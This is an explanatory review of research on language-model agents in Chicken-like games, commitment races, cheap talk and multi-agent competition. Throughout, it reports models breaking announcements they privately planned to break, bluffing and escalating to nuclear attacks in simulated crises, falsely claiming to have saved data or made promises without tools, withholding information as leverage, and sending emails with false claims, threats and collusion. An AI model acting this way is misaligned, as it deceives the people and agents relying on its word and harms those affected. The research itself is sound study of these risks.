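*GT-HarmBench* found no clear relationship between standard indicators of a model's capability and the social welfare it achieved. Within the GPT-5, Llama and Qwen families, larger models swerved more in Chicken than smaller ones, but Gemini 3 Pro swerved less than the lighter Gemini 3 Flash.

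How well a model understands the game doesn't explain these differences either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast were about equally good at recognising which game a story described, scoring 91% and 90%. Yet both sides swerved in 94% of Claude's Chicken scenarios and only 40% of Grok's. The gap apparently came from different preferences about the outcome or different expectations of the other side.

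### Threats in simulated nuclear crises

A single choice between two options gives players no chance to threaten, bluff or build a reputation. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) put models in charge of rival nuclear powers for up to 40 turns. The models were Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025 version), GPT-5.2 and a preview version of Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

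On every turn, each model assessed the situation and the other side's credibility, then predicted the rival's next move. It then chose a public signal of its intentions and a private action, and the two didn't have to match. Both sides acted at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender through diplomatic protests and conventional war to nuclear attacks on cities. The more aggressive side gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. A nuclear-level action also had a small chance of accidentally escalating further.

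| Model | Record without a deadline | Record with a deadline | Overall record | Games with explicit reasoning about commitment | Actions that matched the signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 8–4 | 85% | 72–75% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 6–6 | 62% | 72–75% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 4–8 | 71% | 50% |

The records exclude games that models played against copies of themselves. There are too few games for the exact win rates to mean much, but Payne describes some striking differences in how the models played.

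At low levels of escalation, 84% of Claude's actions matched its signals. In the middle of the range, which included nuclear threats, it went beyond its signal 70% of the time. Its rivals could see this history but didn't adapt to it. Gemini exceeded its signals at every level and often described its unpredictability as a strategic asset. That may have been partly role-play, since the instructions described one of the two leaders as unpredictable.

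GPT-5.2 usually signaled restraint and then showed it. Its rivals predicted that it would not respond forcefully, so they escalated. GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline. In games that had to end by a fixed turn, it was far more aggressive and won six of eight. In one of these, it spent 18 turns building a reputation for restraint and then launched a large nuclear attack, which the accident rule turned into all-out war. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so time pressure may not be the only cause of the change.

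The games without deadlines show the weakness of agents that reliably swerve in *GT-HarmBench*, because a rival who is confident that an agent will swerve has a strong reason to press harder. The deadline games suggest that an agent's restraint in one setting may poorly predict its behavior in another, which is dangerous for a rival that has learned to rely on that restraint.

Threats rarely made the other side back down. It lowered its level of escalation after only 25% of nuclear-level actions, and after 18% of actions at or above the level of limited nuclear use. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even a symbolic one. The most accommodating action any model took was to return all forces to their starting positions, which accounted for about 7% of actions.

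### How far the crises resemble Chicken

These results seem at first to contradict the finding that models readily swerve. The crises resemble Chicken in some ways. Both sides chose at the same time, each wanted the other to back down, and if both had chosen all-out nuclear war, they would have destroyed each other.

But the incentives differed from those in Chicken, where the best response to a rival who goes straight is to swerve. In these crises, a side could still win if it matched the other's escalation, but if it held back, it lost territory and eventually the game. Both sides could use nuclear weapons without ending the contest, and every game produced a winner. Payne compares the design to a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

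The stories also included reasons not to yield. In one, three allies would reconsider their security commitments if the leader's country looked weak. In another, the side that hesitated faced annihilation. A model that relied on these descriptions might reasonably have treated backing down as just as bad as a collision.

Players also had no way to make an irreversible commitment, as a driver in Chicken does by throwing out the steering wheel. Their signals were cheap talk, and a rival saw each one only after choosing its own action for that turn. The rules also weakened the gravest threats. Until a player had used a nuclear weapon, threatening to destroy cities gained no more territory than threatening military forces. So when a model stood firm against a threat, its rival could still back down, and we can't tell from this what the model would do if the rival couldn't.

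### Playing against a copy

Copies of one model may meet often if many people use the same model as their agent. Za, Panos and Cuhel analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models to study how models treat copies of themselves. The study found that models appeared to favour their copies because they inferred that the copies' choices would correlate with their own, not because of shared identity. Models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with theirs as with a correlated copy.

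This makes sense in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If Bob will certainly do whatever Alice does, they will either both cooperate, which gives her 1 in the version used earlier, or both defect, which gives her 0. If he mirrors her only some of the time and otherwise chooses independently, cooperating is still better for her when the chance of mirroring is above one in three.

In Chicken, caution becomes worthwhile at a much lower correlation. Suppose Bob mirrors Alice with probability *c* and otherwise swerves. She expects 0 from swerving and 1 × (1 − *c*) − 10 × *c* = 1 − 11*c* from going straight, so she should swerve if she thinks there is more than about a 9% chance that he will mirror her.

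Players whose choices are correlated risk crashing if they don't take the correlation into account. Two copies of a model with the same training are likely to reach the same conclusion. If each decides that the other will swerve, both drive straight and crash, as the learning programs in the previous section did. The same reasoning would lead both to throw out their steering wheels.

Correlation also spoils the mixed equilibrium, which assumes that the drivers randomise independently. If each still goes straight one time in ten, their results depend on how closely their choices match:

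| Correlation between the drivers' choices | Chance of a crash | Expected payoff for each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | −0.1 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | −0.55 |
| 1 | 10% | −1 |

The results for Grok 4.1 Fast in *GT-HarmBench* look like a milder case of this. It went straight in about 40% of its answers. If its two answers in each scenario had been independent, the two sides would have crashed about 16% of the time. They crashed close to 21% of the time, probably because scenarios that led the model to go straight on one side often led it to do the same on the other.

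Two copies of a model with identical information can't reliably arrange for exactly one of them to yield unless something distinguishes them, such as a shared coin toss that assigns their roles. Without that, the best they can do is both swerve, and a model that expects the other's choice to match its own has good reason to swerve. But a model may not realise that it is dealing with a copy, and nothing in the *GT-HarmBench* prompt would have indicated this.

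Instructions may not help predictably, either. Za and colleagues found that telling a model to be "rational" could have opposite effects in different models. But after observing a model in only five to ten scenarios, they could predict about half of the variation in its behaviour in new ones. In Chicken, such predictions would help a developer identify a model that tends to crash, but they would also help a rival identify one that tends to yield.

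### Whether models yield to a committed rival

Kokotajlo's argument depends on agents that are both bullies and cowards, and the experiments bear on the two halves of that description quite differently.

The message and contract results in *GT-HarmBench* are direct evidence that many models act as bullies. When told that the other side would swerve, they often went straight, as a selfish consequentialist would.

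The evidence that language models yield to a committed rival is indirect. A model that swerves in 97% of scenarios when it knows nothing about the other side's choice would presumably also swerve for a rival who had thrown out the steering wheel, since going straight would then be even more dangerous. But a person who gives way out of courtesy may refuse to give way to a bully, and a model trained on human writing could have learned to do the same. Payne's models stood firm against most threats, but yielding in that setting was ruinous and the threats weren't binding.

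Researchers could run the missing test simply by reusing the same Chicken stories and contracts and having each prompt say that the other side is bound to go straight. An agent that always gives in to threats would swerve every time. An agent following Yudkowsky's rule, with the standard payoffs, would go straight slightly more than one time in 11. The difference is small but measurable, since the second agent would have a more than 99% chance of going straight at least once in 50 encounters.

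Researchers would need to repeat each scenario to tell whether a model randomises or always refuses in the same one scenario in 11 and yields in the others. If it always refuses in the same ones, a rival who knew which they were could commit safely in the rest. *GT-HarmBench* found that models behaved consistently from one run to the next, which suggests that they may be more likely to follow a fixed pattern like this than to randomise.

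## Whether language model agents can bind themselves and race to do so

A brief literature search found no experiment in which language model agents play Chicken and can first choose to bind themselves, though one may exist. For now, the idea that such agents would race to commit rests on theory and on experiments that each cover only part of the situation.

Some of these experiments use Chicken without commitments, as *GT-HarmBench* mostly does. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), most models swerved about 90% of the time at first, and more often when told how similar they were to the other player. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* includes Chicken and cheap talk, but as separate games. The contracts in *GT-HarmBench* came closest to a commitment in Chicken, but the researchers wrote them into the prompts, so no model decided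 whether to sign one.

### What a race requires

For a race to start, an agent needs a means of binding itself, and its rival must be able to see the commitment and have reason to believe it will hold. The agent also needs a reason to hurry, such as the fear that it will have to yield if the rival commits first. A language model agent could try to bind itself, or its operator could try to bind it, in at least four ways:

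| Means | What holds the agent to it | What the rival can check | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public statement | Its reputation, if anything | The statement, but not the intention behind it | The agent does something else |
| Fixed prompt | The model's tendency to follow instructions | Nothing, unless someone reveals the prompt | The model ignores the prompt, or the operator edits it |
| Submitted code | The game runs the program as written | The program, if the players exchange code | The rival misreads the program, or the player replaces it |
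| Outside enforcement | A lock or penalty that the agent doesn't control | The terms, and whether the enforcer is reliable | The penalty is too small, or someone cancels it |

Researchers have studied public statements the most, although these bind an agent least.

### How often agents keep their word

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi and colleagues put GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick in groups of five for ten rounds. In each round, every agent first wrote a private plan for what it would do and say. The agents then announced their intended actions one after another, each seeing the earlier announcements, and then privately chose their real actions. After every round, they saw what everyone had done and rated each other's trustworthiness.

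Two of the six games resemble Chicken, though none is Chicken itself. In the El Farol Bar game, an agent that goes to the bar gets 10 if at most two of the five agents go and −5 if more do, while an agent that stays home gets 0. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, each volunteer gets 0 and everyone else gets 1, unless nobody volunteers, in which case all five get −5. With two players, this game would be Chicken except that a volunteer gets the same payoff whether or not the other player also volunteers.

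The table shows how often agents broke their announcements when all five used the same model. The figure in brackets is the share of all decisions in which the agent broke its announcement and had already planned to do so.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma: five people split a restaurant bill | 97% (97%) | 27% (26%) | 98% (98%) |
| El Farol Bar | 49% (16%) | 37% (27%) | 99% (99%) |
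| Tragedy of the Commons: overfishing destroys the catch | 74% (40%) | 54% (48%) | 10% (3%) |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 29% (1%) | 62% (28%) | 66% (57%) |
| Public Goods: contributions grow and everyone shares them | 26% (24%) | 20% (18%) | 88% (83%) |
| Weakest Link: the lowest effort sets everyone's reward | 15% (12%) | 0% (0%) | 25% (19%) |

No model was honest or dishonest in every game. Claude never broke its word in Weakest Link, where everyone does best if all make the maximum effort and nobody gains by misleading the others. This fits the earlier point that talk is more credible when players' interests agree.

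In their private plans, agents often wrote that they would break their promises, though Shi and colleagues caution that a written plan may not reflect how the model reached its decision. The planning prompt also asked separately what the agent would do and what it would say, which may have suggested that the two could differ. GPT-5.2 was an exception in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where it usually broke its announcements without having planned to. Its announcements still did not bind it, even if it changed its mind only after hearing the others.

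### Bluffs and crashes in the games closest to Chicken

The detailed results for the Volunteer's Dilemma include a collision much like the one theorists fear. In the first round, groups of Claude agents and groups of Llama agents both averaged exactly −5, which is possible only if no agent volunteered in any of the 20 trials. About 60% of the Claude agents and 98% of the Llama agents broke their announcements in that round, so they must have announced that they would volunteer, and each apparently left the job to the others.

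Both models did better after the first round. Over all ten rounds, though, groups of each of the three models averaged less than the 0 that an agent could have guaranteed itself by volunteering every time.

Llama agents made the opposite mistake in the El Farol game. In nearly every round, they announced that they would go to the bar and then stayed home, as they had privately planned. The equivalent in Chicken is a driver who always announces that she will go straight and then swerves. The payoffs imply that Llama agents went to the bar only once in about 1,000 decisions. If two of the five had gone each time, the group would have averaged 4 per agent instead of almost nothing.

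A rival could exploit this bluff by ignoring it. A single Claude agent among four Llama agents averaged 7.40 when it announced first and 8.55 when it announced last. In the latter case, the Llama agents averaged 0.04. *When Agents Lie* describes the payoff gaps in this game as below 0.40 in its text, but its full results include this gap of 8.51. A single GPT-5.2 agent in the same position earned 1.30 or 3.30, so it took much less advantage of the Llama agents' caution.

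The El Farol results are also a rough test of whether speaking first helps. If announcements worked as commitments, an agent should gain by announcing first that it is going. But a lone agent of one model among four of another did better announcing first in three of the six pairings and better announcing last in the other three. The researchers assigned the speaking order, so the experiment can't show whether agents would have hurried to speak first.

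### When one model takes announcements more seriously

Shi and colleagues argue that models disagree about what an announcement means. Their main evidence comes from the Diner's Dilemma, a five-player Prisoner's Dilemma. Each diner does better by ordering the expensive dish, but they each get 3 if everyone orders the cheap dish and only 2 if everyone orders the expensive one.

A single Llama agent did badly here:

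| The other four agents | Llama, announcing first | The others' average | Llama, announcing last | The others' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.82 | 2.37 | 0.23 | 2.68 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.02 | 2.62 | −0.10 | 2.67 |

The gap appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten. Shi and colleagues explain that Llama treated announcements as binding and ordered the cheap dish when the others said they would, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treated announcements as cheap talk and ordered the expensive dish. This would also explain why Llama did worse when it announced last, since it had then received more announcements to rely on.

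Other results make this explanation less certain. In all-Llama groups, almost every agent announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, so Llama may simply have preferred the cheap dish whatever the others announced. Shi and colleagues also measured how often agents' actions matched other agents' announcements. When Llama announced first among four Claude agents, its actions matched their announcements 55% of the time, and their actions matched its announcement 80% of the time. But this measure doesn't distinguish following an announcement from happening to make the same choice. Two Llama agents among three GPT-5.2 agents came out ahead by 2.85, which is hard to explain if Llama is generally too trusting.

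If the explanation is right, pairing models from different companies could be dangerous in Chicken. Suppose Bob treats "I'm going straight" as binding and Alice treats it as non-binding. Alice can win by saying it, even though she could still swerve. But if Bob says it first, she may ignore him, and they could crash because he thinks his statement has settled who will swerve.

### Learning to believe announcements

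Repeated play can make announcements more reliable even when nothing enforces them. When Claude and GPT-5.2 agents played the Diner's Dilemma together, both at first promised to order the cheap dish and then ordered the expensive one about 90% of the time. By the fourth round, they were truthfully announcing that they would order the expensive dish. Their average trust in each other rose from about 1.3 to 4 on a five-point scale, although their payoffs never changed.

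An agent with a record like this could make a credible threat in Chicken. If Bob has seen Alice go straight every time she said she would, he has good reason to swerve. Her reputation works as a soft commitment device, but it takes time to develop and doesn't help two agents who meet only once. It also works only if her rival has seen or heard of her earlier behaviour.

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the one-off case with nine models and the same six games. They assigned each model an announcement, told it what the others had announced and asked it to act. Models broke their assigned announcements in 56.6% of scenarios on average, and the rate was almost the same in groups of three, four and five.

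The researchers then had GPT-5.1 read the models' reasoning in 20,428 of these cases. Most models usually broke the promise without mentioning it in their reasoning. They may have chosen the best action from the payoffs alone and given the promise no weight. But the models had not really made the promise themselves, and they might give more weight to one they had.

Breaking an announcement was sometimes sensible. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* separates deviations that help the agent without harming the group from those that help the agent but harm the group. In the El Farol and Volunteer's games, every profitable deviation is harmless to the group. For example, an agent that said it would not volunteer can save everyone by volunteering when the others have also refused. Likewise, in Chicken, an agent that will abandon its threat to avoid a crash is worse at forcing its opponent to yield but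 much less likely to crash.

### Promises an agent has no means to keep

An agent may fail to keep a promise because its software gives it no way to do so. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) give the example of a chatbot that says it will remind a user tomorrow, even though it won't run again until the user writes. They call a promise empty if nothing in the agent's tools or surrounding software can carry it out. Anyone who knows how the agent is set up can spot an empty promise without waiting to see whether the agent keeps it.

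The same problem could arise in Chicken. Suppose Alice announces today that she will go straight tomorrow, but a new copy of the model, with no memory of today's conversation, will do the driving. Her announcement doesn't bind that copy, even if she is sincere. Bob can ignore the announcement if he knows this, but otherwise he may swerve because he wrongly believes she is committed.

Tang and colleagues tested models on 293 requests for later action, such as reminders and messages from a human colleague. They gave the models one of five setups: no tools, basic tools such as a clock, or the basic tools plus a scheduler, a memory, or a way to pass work to human staff. A response counted as a failure if it made an empty promise, falsely claimed to have done something, or made a promise without using the tool the agent had for keeping it.

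The main results combine four open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 8 to 14 billion parameters each:

| Setup | Responses that failed |
|---|---|
| No tools | 45.9% |
| Basic tools | 32.8% |
| Basic tools and a memory | 28.8% |
| Basic tools and a way to pass work to staff | 23.7% |
| Basic tools and a scheduler | 14.8% |

GPT-6.1 Sol, a frontier model from OpenAI, failed only 4.4% of the time without tools, mostly because it said what it couldn't do. It also judged all the responses, including its own, and tended to count more failures than human annotators did. After allowing for false alarms, Tang and colleagues calculate that the open-weight models failed at least 31.5% of the time without tools.

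Models sometimes failed to use the right tool even when they had it. Open-weight models with a scheduler didn't call it for 7.6% of the promises that needed it, excluding replies that mainly asked the user for more details. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the rate was 1.2%, too low to distinguish from zero in this sample. In 10.4% of their responses, open-weight models with a memory claimed to have saved something when they hadn't.

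An agent in a commitment race might have a tool that locks in its move. It could announce that it had committed without calling the tool, then swerve when its rival went straight. A rival that had seen many such announcements would learn to ignore them and check the record of tool calls. Even calling the tool may not bind the agent, because it or its operator might be able to cancel the scheduled action.

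### Instructions in a fixed prompt

An operator can also try to commit an agent by writing "always go straight" into its prompt. The agent usually can't edit this prompt, so the instruction is fixed from its point of view. But the commitment is the operator's, and the operator can still change it.

Models don't follow such instructions perfectly. Tang and colleagues explicitly told the open-weight models never to promise a later action they hadn't arranged. Without tools, this cut failures by 40.6 percentage points, to about 5%. With a scheduler, it cut failures by only 4.4 points, to about 10%, and the models refused more requests they could have handled. Just telling the models what their software could do cut failures by 20.9 points without tools and made no difference with a scheduler.

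A prompt that makes Alice go straight 90% of the time would still be enough to make Bob swerve, since he yields whenever he puts the chance above 10%. Proving this to Bob is harder. Telling him what the prompt says is just another announcement, so he needs evidence that the prompt is genuine, that it will still be in place when they meet, and that her model tends to obey such prompts. Za and colleagues found that the same instruction can affect models differently, so he would probably need to test her model in particular.

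### Programs that the other side can read

Code can solve some of these problems. In an open-source game, each player submits a program that chooses its moves, and each program can read the other's code before choosing. A player can't depart from its program during play, and a rival that can read code can see what the program will do.

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested how well language models can read such programs. They took 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library and asked models whether each would cooperate for ten rounds in a row with a player that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the strategies' names were removed, and 84% of the time when every name in the code was replaced with a meaningless string. Several models did much better when told to reason step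 by step. Mistral Small, for example, improved from 40% to 80% on the original code.

This is probably good enough to recognise a one-line program that always goes straight. More subtle commitments are harder to show. Models were less accurate with programs that randomise, as Yudkowsky's proposal for resisting bullies requires. A rival that misreads such a program as one that always yields would commit anyway, and the two would sometimes crash.

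Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of Kimi K2, an open-weight model, write programs to play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, players move around a grid collecting coins and can take coins that belong to the other player, which leaves that player worse off. Each match had ten stages. Before each stage, an agent could read its opponent's program from the previous stage and rewrite its own.

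The researchers gave the agents different goals. Some were to maximise their payoff, some were to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others were to use deception where it helped. The programs reflected these goals:

- Agents told to avoid deception mostly wrote defences against exploitation, and were the main ones to imitate their opponents.
- Agents told to deceive tried to exploit their opponents most often, and only they used feints.
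- Agents told only to maximise their payoff mixed exploitation with defence.

The deceptive agents did not substantially outscore their opponents in either game. This is mildly encouraging for commitments made in code, where an agent could try to deceive its opponent with a program that only looks committed. But the opponents were copies of the same model, and a stronger model might write deceptive programs that a weaker one would fail to detect.

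### What open code would do to the race

That experiment did not involve Chicken, but the game's standard payoffs show what readable programs would change. Suppose Alice and Bob submit their programs at the same time, and each can submit either "always straight" or a program that reads its opponent and swerves against either one. This is the same choice between committing and waiting as before, so they are playing Chicken again. They can still choose incompatible commitments even when commitments are perfectly visible and binding, because each must submit a program before seeing the other's.

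A different program removes the incentive to submit "always straight". It swerves if the other program is an exact copy of itself, and otherwise goes straight with probability 0.1. If both players submit it, both swerve and get 0. If Bob replaces his copy with "always straight", he expects 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1. He also expects −0.1 from "always swerve". Since he can't gain by changing his program, the pair is a program equilibrium. In Chicken without commitments, there is no equilibrium in which both players always swerve.

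The solution is fragile, though. Bob's program must not be able to predict the random choice, or it could go straight exactly when Alice's program was going to swerve. The players must also submit identical programs, and two models writing independently probably wouldn't. If their programs differed, neither would recognise the other as a copy. Each would then go straight one time in ten, which gives the mixed equilibrium with its 1% chance of a crash. The solution also leaves the equilibria in which one player always goes straight and the other always swerves, so the players still have to settle on the same equilibrium.

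The Open Strategy Dictator Game applies the idea of open strategies to texts in ordinary language instead of code. Such texts would be easier for people to check, and a model could write "I will swerve for anyone who treats me fairly" without defining fairness in a program. But some model has to interpret the text, and two readers may disagree about what it requires, as models seem to disagree about announcements. Sharing a text also binds a player only if something makes the player follow it.

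### Enforcement from outside

Researchers began studying outside enforcement for language model agents around 2024. In *Get It Cooperating*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues examined whether commitment devices could help these agents cooperate. Earlier work had found that such devices had large benefits for agents trained by reinforcement learning. Flashbots, an organisation that works on blockchain markets, proposed research on the same question in *FRP-38* because it expected language model agents to soon take high-stakes actions in business.

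Blockchains appealed to these researchers because a program on one can hold a deposit and apply fixed rules to it without relying on a single trusted party. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (2023) describes how such a program could support a game in which a signal, like a traffic light, recommends an action to each player. A player commits to destroying something worth more than 1 if it disobeys, which makes obeying more attractive.

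The same device could help an agent win at Chicken. As calculated earlier, a driver who bets on going straight must stake more than 9 with the standard payoffs. If Alice deposited that much with a program that Bob can inspect, he could see that she would lose more by swerving than by crashing. Such a deposit would meet the first three requirements for a race better than any announcement, and language model agents that can make payments could probably use one already.

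But outside enforcement covers only what the enforcer can observe and control. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* notes that even players who commit through mutually readable programs seem to need some commitment to the game itself. If Alice can reach the road through another agent, or Bob can pay someone to release her deposit, the apparent commitment may not determine the outcome.

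### Testing for a race directly

A direct test would let the models decide whether to commit. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) describes a suitable structure, the commitment game, in which each agent first makes a commitment and then chooses an action. In one extension, agents can decline to commit. For Chicken, each agent would privately choose to lock in "straight" or wait. The software would enforce any commitment, show both agents who had committed, and let any agent that had waited choose its action.

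With the standard payoffs, each agent in the symmetric equilibrium would lock itself into going straight in about 11% of games. The agents would crash in about 2% of games, including some in which both waited and then went straight. If each locked itself in half the time, independently of the other, they would crash in at least a quarter of games. Copies of one model might crash even more often, because they are likely to commit in the same games.

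A high rate of commitment could mean that models are racing to commit, or just that they tend to go straight. Researchers could check this by telling some agents that their rival won't see the commitment until after the drive. A hidden commitment can't make the rival swerve, so an agent trying to influence its rival would have little reason to make one. A model that committed just as often in this condition would probably be showing plain aggression.

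To test whether agents race to commit, researchers could give them several chances to commit and vary how soon each learns of the other's choice. An agent trying to avoid having to yield should commit early if it expects to learn its rival's choice soon, and should have less reason to rush if it will learn only after its last chance to commit. The agents would also need to understand that a commitment is binding, which researchers should test separately. Researchers should also check that any agent claiming to have committed actually used the commitment tool.

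## Whether more capable models reach worse outcomes

No known experiment lets language models choose whether to commit in Chicken, so the evidence on capability comes mostly from other games. Two papers from 2026 report that newer models or more sophisticated groups of agents can do worse collectively. Other papers find no clear relation, or opposite trends in models from different companies. Definitions of capability vary across these papers, and few of the games they study are much like Chicken.

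### Competing for a scarce resource

Chicken extends to many players, as in the El Farol Bar game, where going to the bar is worthwhile only if few others go. The same problem arises when electric cars share a small charging site.

In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) had seven small language models play a game of this kind. In each round, an agent either tries to use a limited resource or holds back. If demand stays within capacity, agents that tried score 1 and agents that held back score −1. If demand exceeds capacity, the scores switch. Agents can't make commitments.

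The models have 124 to 410 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and they don't reason about the game. Each reads a list of recent demand figures and predicts the next one. Software outside the model turns the prediction into a probability that the agent will try. A separate setting determines whether the agent tends to follow the prediction or do the opposite.

In Johnson's study, greater intelligence means a more sophisticated population of agents, not a better model. In the simplest of the five populations, every agent tries at random, with probability equal to the capacity divided by the number of agents. The others add a mixture of models, a learning rule that adjusts each agent's setting, or both. The most sophisticated also sorts agents with similar settings into "tribes".

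Which population did best depended on the ratio of capacity to the number of agents. Below about one half, the simplest population overloaded the resource least often. Above about 0.6, the two most sophisticated populations hardly ever overloaded it. The tribal population usually split into two opposing groups of three, with one agent left over. Members of a group tend to act together, and three agents doing so overload a resource with room for two but not one with room for four. Johnson found a similar crossover with 11 and 15 agents.

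When the resource had room for only one agent, the tribal population overloaded it in 91.5% of rounds. The simplest population would overload it in about 26% of rounds, since each of its seven agents tries to use it one time in seven. But Johnson gave these simpler agents the right probability from the start, which is an advantage unrelated to their simplicity.

Overload is also a poor measure of how well the agents scored. If the resource has room for one of the seven agents and exactly one tries to use it, that agent gains 1 and the other six lose 1 each, for a total of −5. If two try, the resource overloads and both lose 1, but the five that held back gain 1 each, for a total of 3. With room for only one or two agents, the total is highest when one more agent tries than the resource can hold.

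This scoring also explains how, with room for one, the tribal agents that followed their predictions won 84% of the time even as the system kept failing. To win that often, they must have held back in at least three quarters of rounds while others collided. A driver in two-player Chicken can't win this way, because a crash hurts both drivers. Overload is also not a disaster in Johnson's game, since an agent that tries during an overload loses no more than one that holds back when the resource has room.

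Johnson also cites an experiment by Mori and Johnson that put GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the same game, and says that larger, more capable models did worse. This is closer to what the title suggests, but the three models come from different companies and differ in much more than capability.

### Carrying out selfish instructions

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared six models. They asked each model to write strategies for three repeated games, then had the strategies turned into programs. Some prompts asked for a "collective" strategy and others for an "exploitative" one, without defining either word. Groups of 4 to 256 programs from the same model then played together for 20 rounds. The February 2026 version of the paper concluded that newer models tend to produce worse outcomes for society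 when agents put their own gain first.

One of the games, the Collective Risk Dilemma, resembles Chicken. Everyone gets 2 if at least half the players contribute to preventing a disaster, and a player that doesn't contribute gets an extra 1 either way. With two players, the payoffs would be:

| | Bob contributes | Bob does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice contributes** | 2, 2 | 2, 3 |
| **Alice does not** | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |

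This would be Chicken except that a player who contributes gets 2 whatever the other does.

The other two games are less like Chicken. In the Public Goods Game, each player gets 2 per round if everyone contributes and 1 if nobody does, but a player always gains by not contributing. In a fishing game, if all players show restraint, they get 2 each per round, for a total of 40. If they all take as much as they can, they get 4 each in the first round and nothing afterwards, because no fish are left.

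Groups of exploitative programs from Claude Haiku 4.5 got the lowest possible payoff in the Public Goods Game, while those from the older DeepSeek R1 did well. In the fishing game, Claude, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Mini came close to the worst possible result unless most of the programs were collective. Two older models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, did better in mostly exploitative groups.

The older models may have done better because they followed the instructions less closely. Mistral wrote almost the same strategies whether the prompt told it to exploit or cooperate, and a model that ignores a request to exploit others will look cooperative. Claude did the most damage when told to exploit, but when every program was written to cooperate, it was the only model to achieve the best possible result in the fishing game at every group size.

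The comparison has other weaknesses. Llama and Mistral often failed to turn their ideas into working code, and Willis and colleagues kept only the strategies that ran, which probably favoured simple ones. DeepSeek's strategies also changed more than any other model's when the researchers reworded the Public Goods prompt, so its good result in that game may depend on the wording.

GPT-5 Mini failed in a way that looks more like a commitment race. It did extremely badly in the Collective Risk Dilemma in groups of 16 or more, partly because some of its programs assumed a rota, such as even-numbered players contributing in even-numbered rounds, even though the prompt had ruled out such schemes. When other players didn't keep to the rota, these programs stopped contributing to punish them. Like Kokotajlo's two AIs that went to war over the meaning of bullying, they enforced a rule that the other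 side had never accepted. The programs couldn't revise the rule during play, and nobody could read it beforehand.

### General ability as a predictor

An agent may also fail to cooperate when it has nothing to gain by refusing. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) gave ten copies of a model different pieces of information and had them work on tasks that each needed four pieces. An agent loses nothing by sharing a piece, and it keeps the piece it shares. The researchers instructed every agent to maximise the group's revenue. Unlike players in Chicken, these agents have no conflict of interest and no use for a commitment.

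The table shows how many tasks each group completed, as a percentage of what a simple ideal policy achieves. In the second test, software asked for every piece an agent needed, so the result depended mainly on whether agents shared. In the third, software answered every request, so the result depended on whether agents asked for the right pieces and submitted finished tasks.

| Model | Normal play | Requests automated | Replies automated |
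|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

Yadav and colleagues measured capability by scores from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. The correlation between these scores and performance in normal play was only 0.16. For example, OpenAI's o3 completed 17% of the ideal number of tasks, while the weaker o3-mini completed 50%.

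When software made the requests (middle column), the two models did almost equally badly, at 15% and 17%. So o3-mini doesn't seem much more willing to share than o3, although it did much better when left to organise the exchange itself.

Judging by the private notes it wrote before acting, o3 seems to have treated the task as a negotiation. About 39% of its notes mentioned withholding information or using it as leverage, compared with none of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. In one note, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although there was nothing to bargain over. An agent that tends to treat tasks as negotiations might well look for ways to commit itself in Chicken, but this experiment can't test that.

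In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) studied models that ran competing vending-machine businesses for a simulated year and could email each other. The researchers classified 12.6% of 2,583 emails from 13 models as misaligned, meaning they contained a false factual claim, manipulation, a threat or an attempt at collusion. About 65% of the misaligned emails contained false claims and 21% proposed or hinted at collusion, leaving at most about 14% for manipulation and threats combined.

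Li and colleagues ranked 12 of the models by the profit each made running a business alone. This rank had almost no correlation (−0.07) with how often a model sent misaligned emails. Stronger models also did not send more of them to weaker rivals.

Misaligned emails do not directly measure anyone's payoff. Price-fixing, for example, could help all the sellers at their customers' expense. Profits show a different pattern from the emails. The models averaged $3,076 in profit when they ran a business alone and $1,447 when they competed, and the largest drops were among AI companies' flagship models. However, a model that earns a lot alone has more to lose when it has to share customers.

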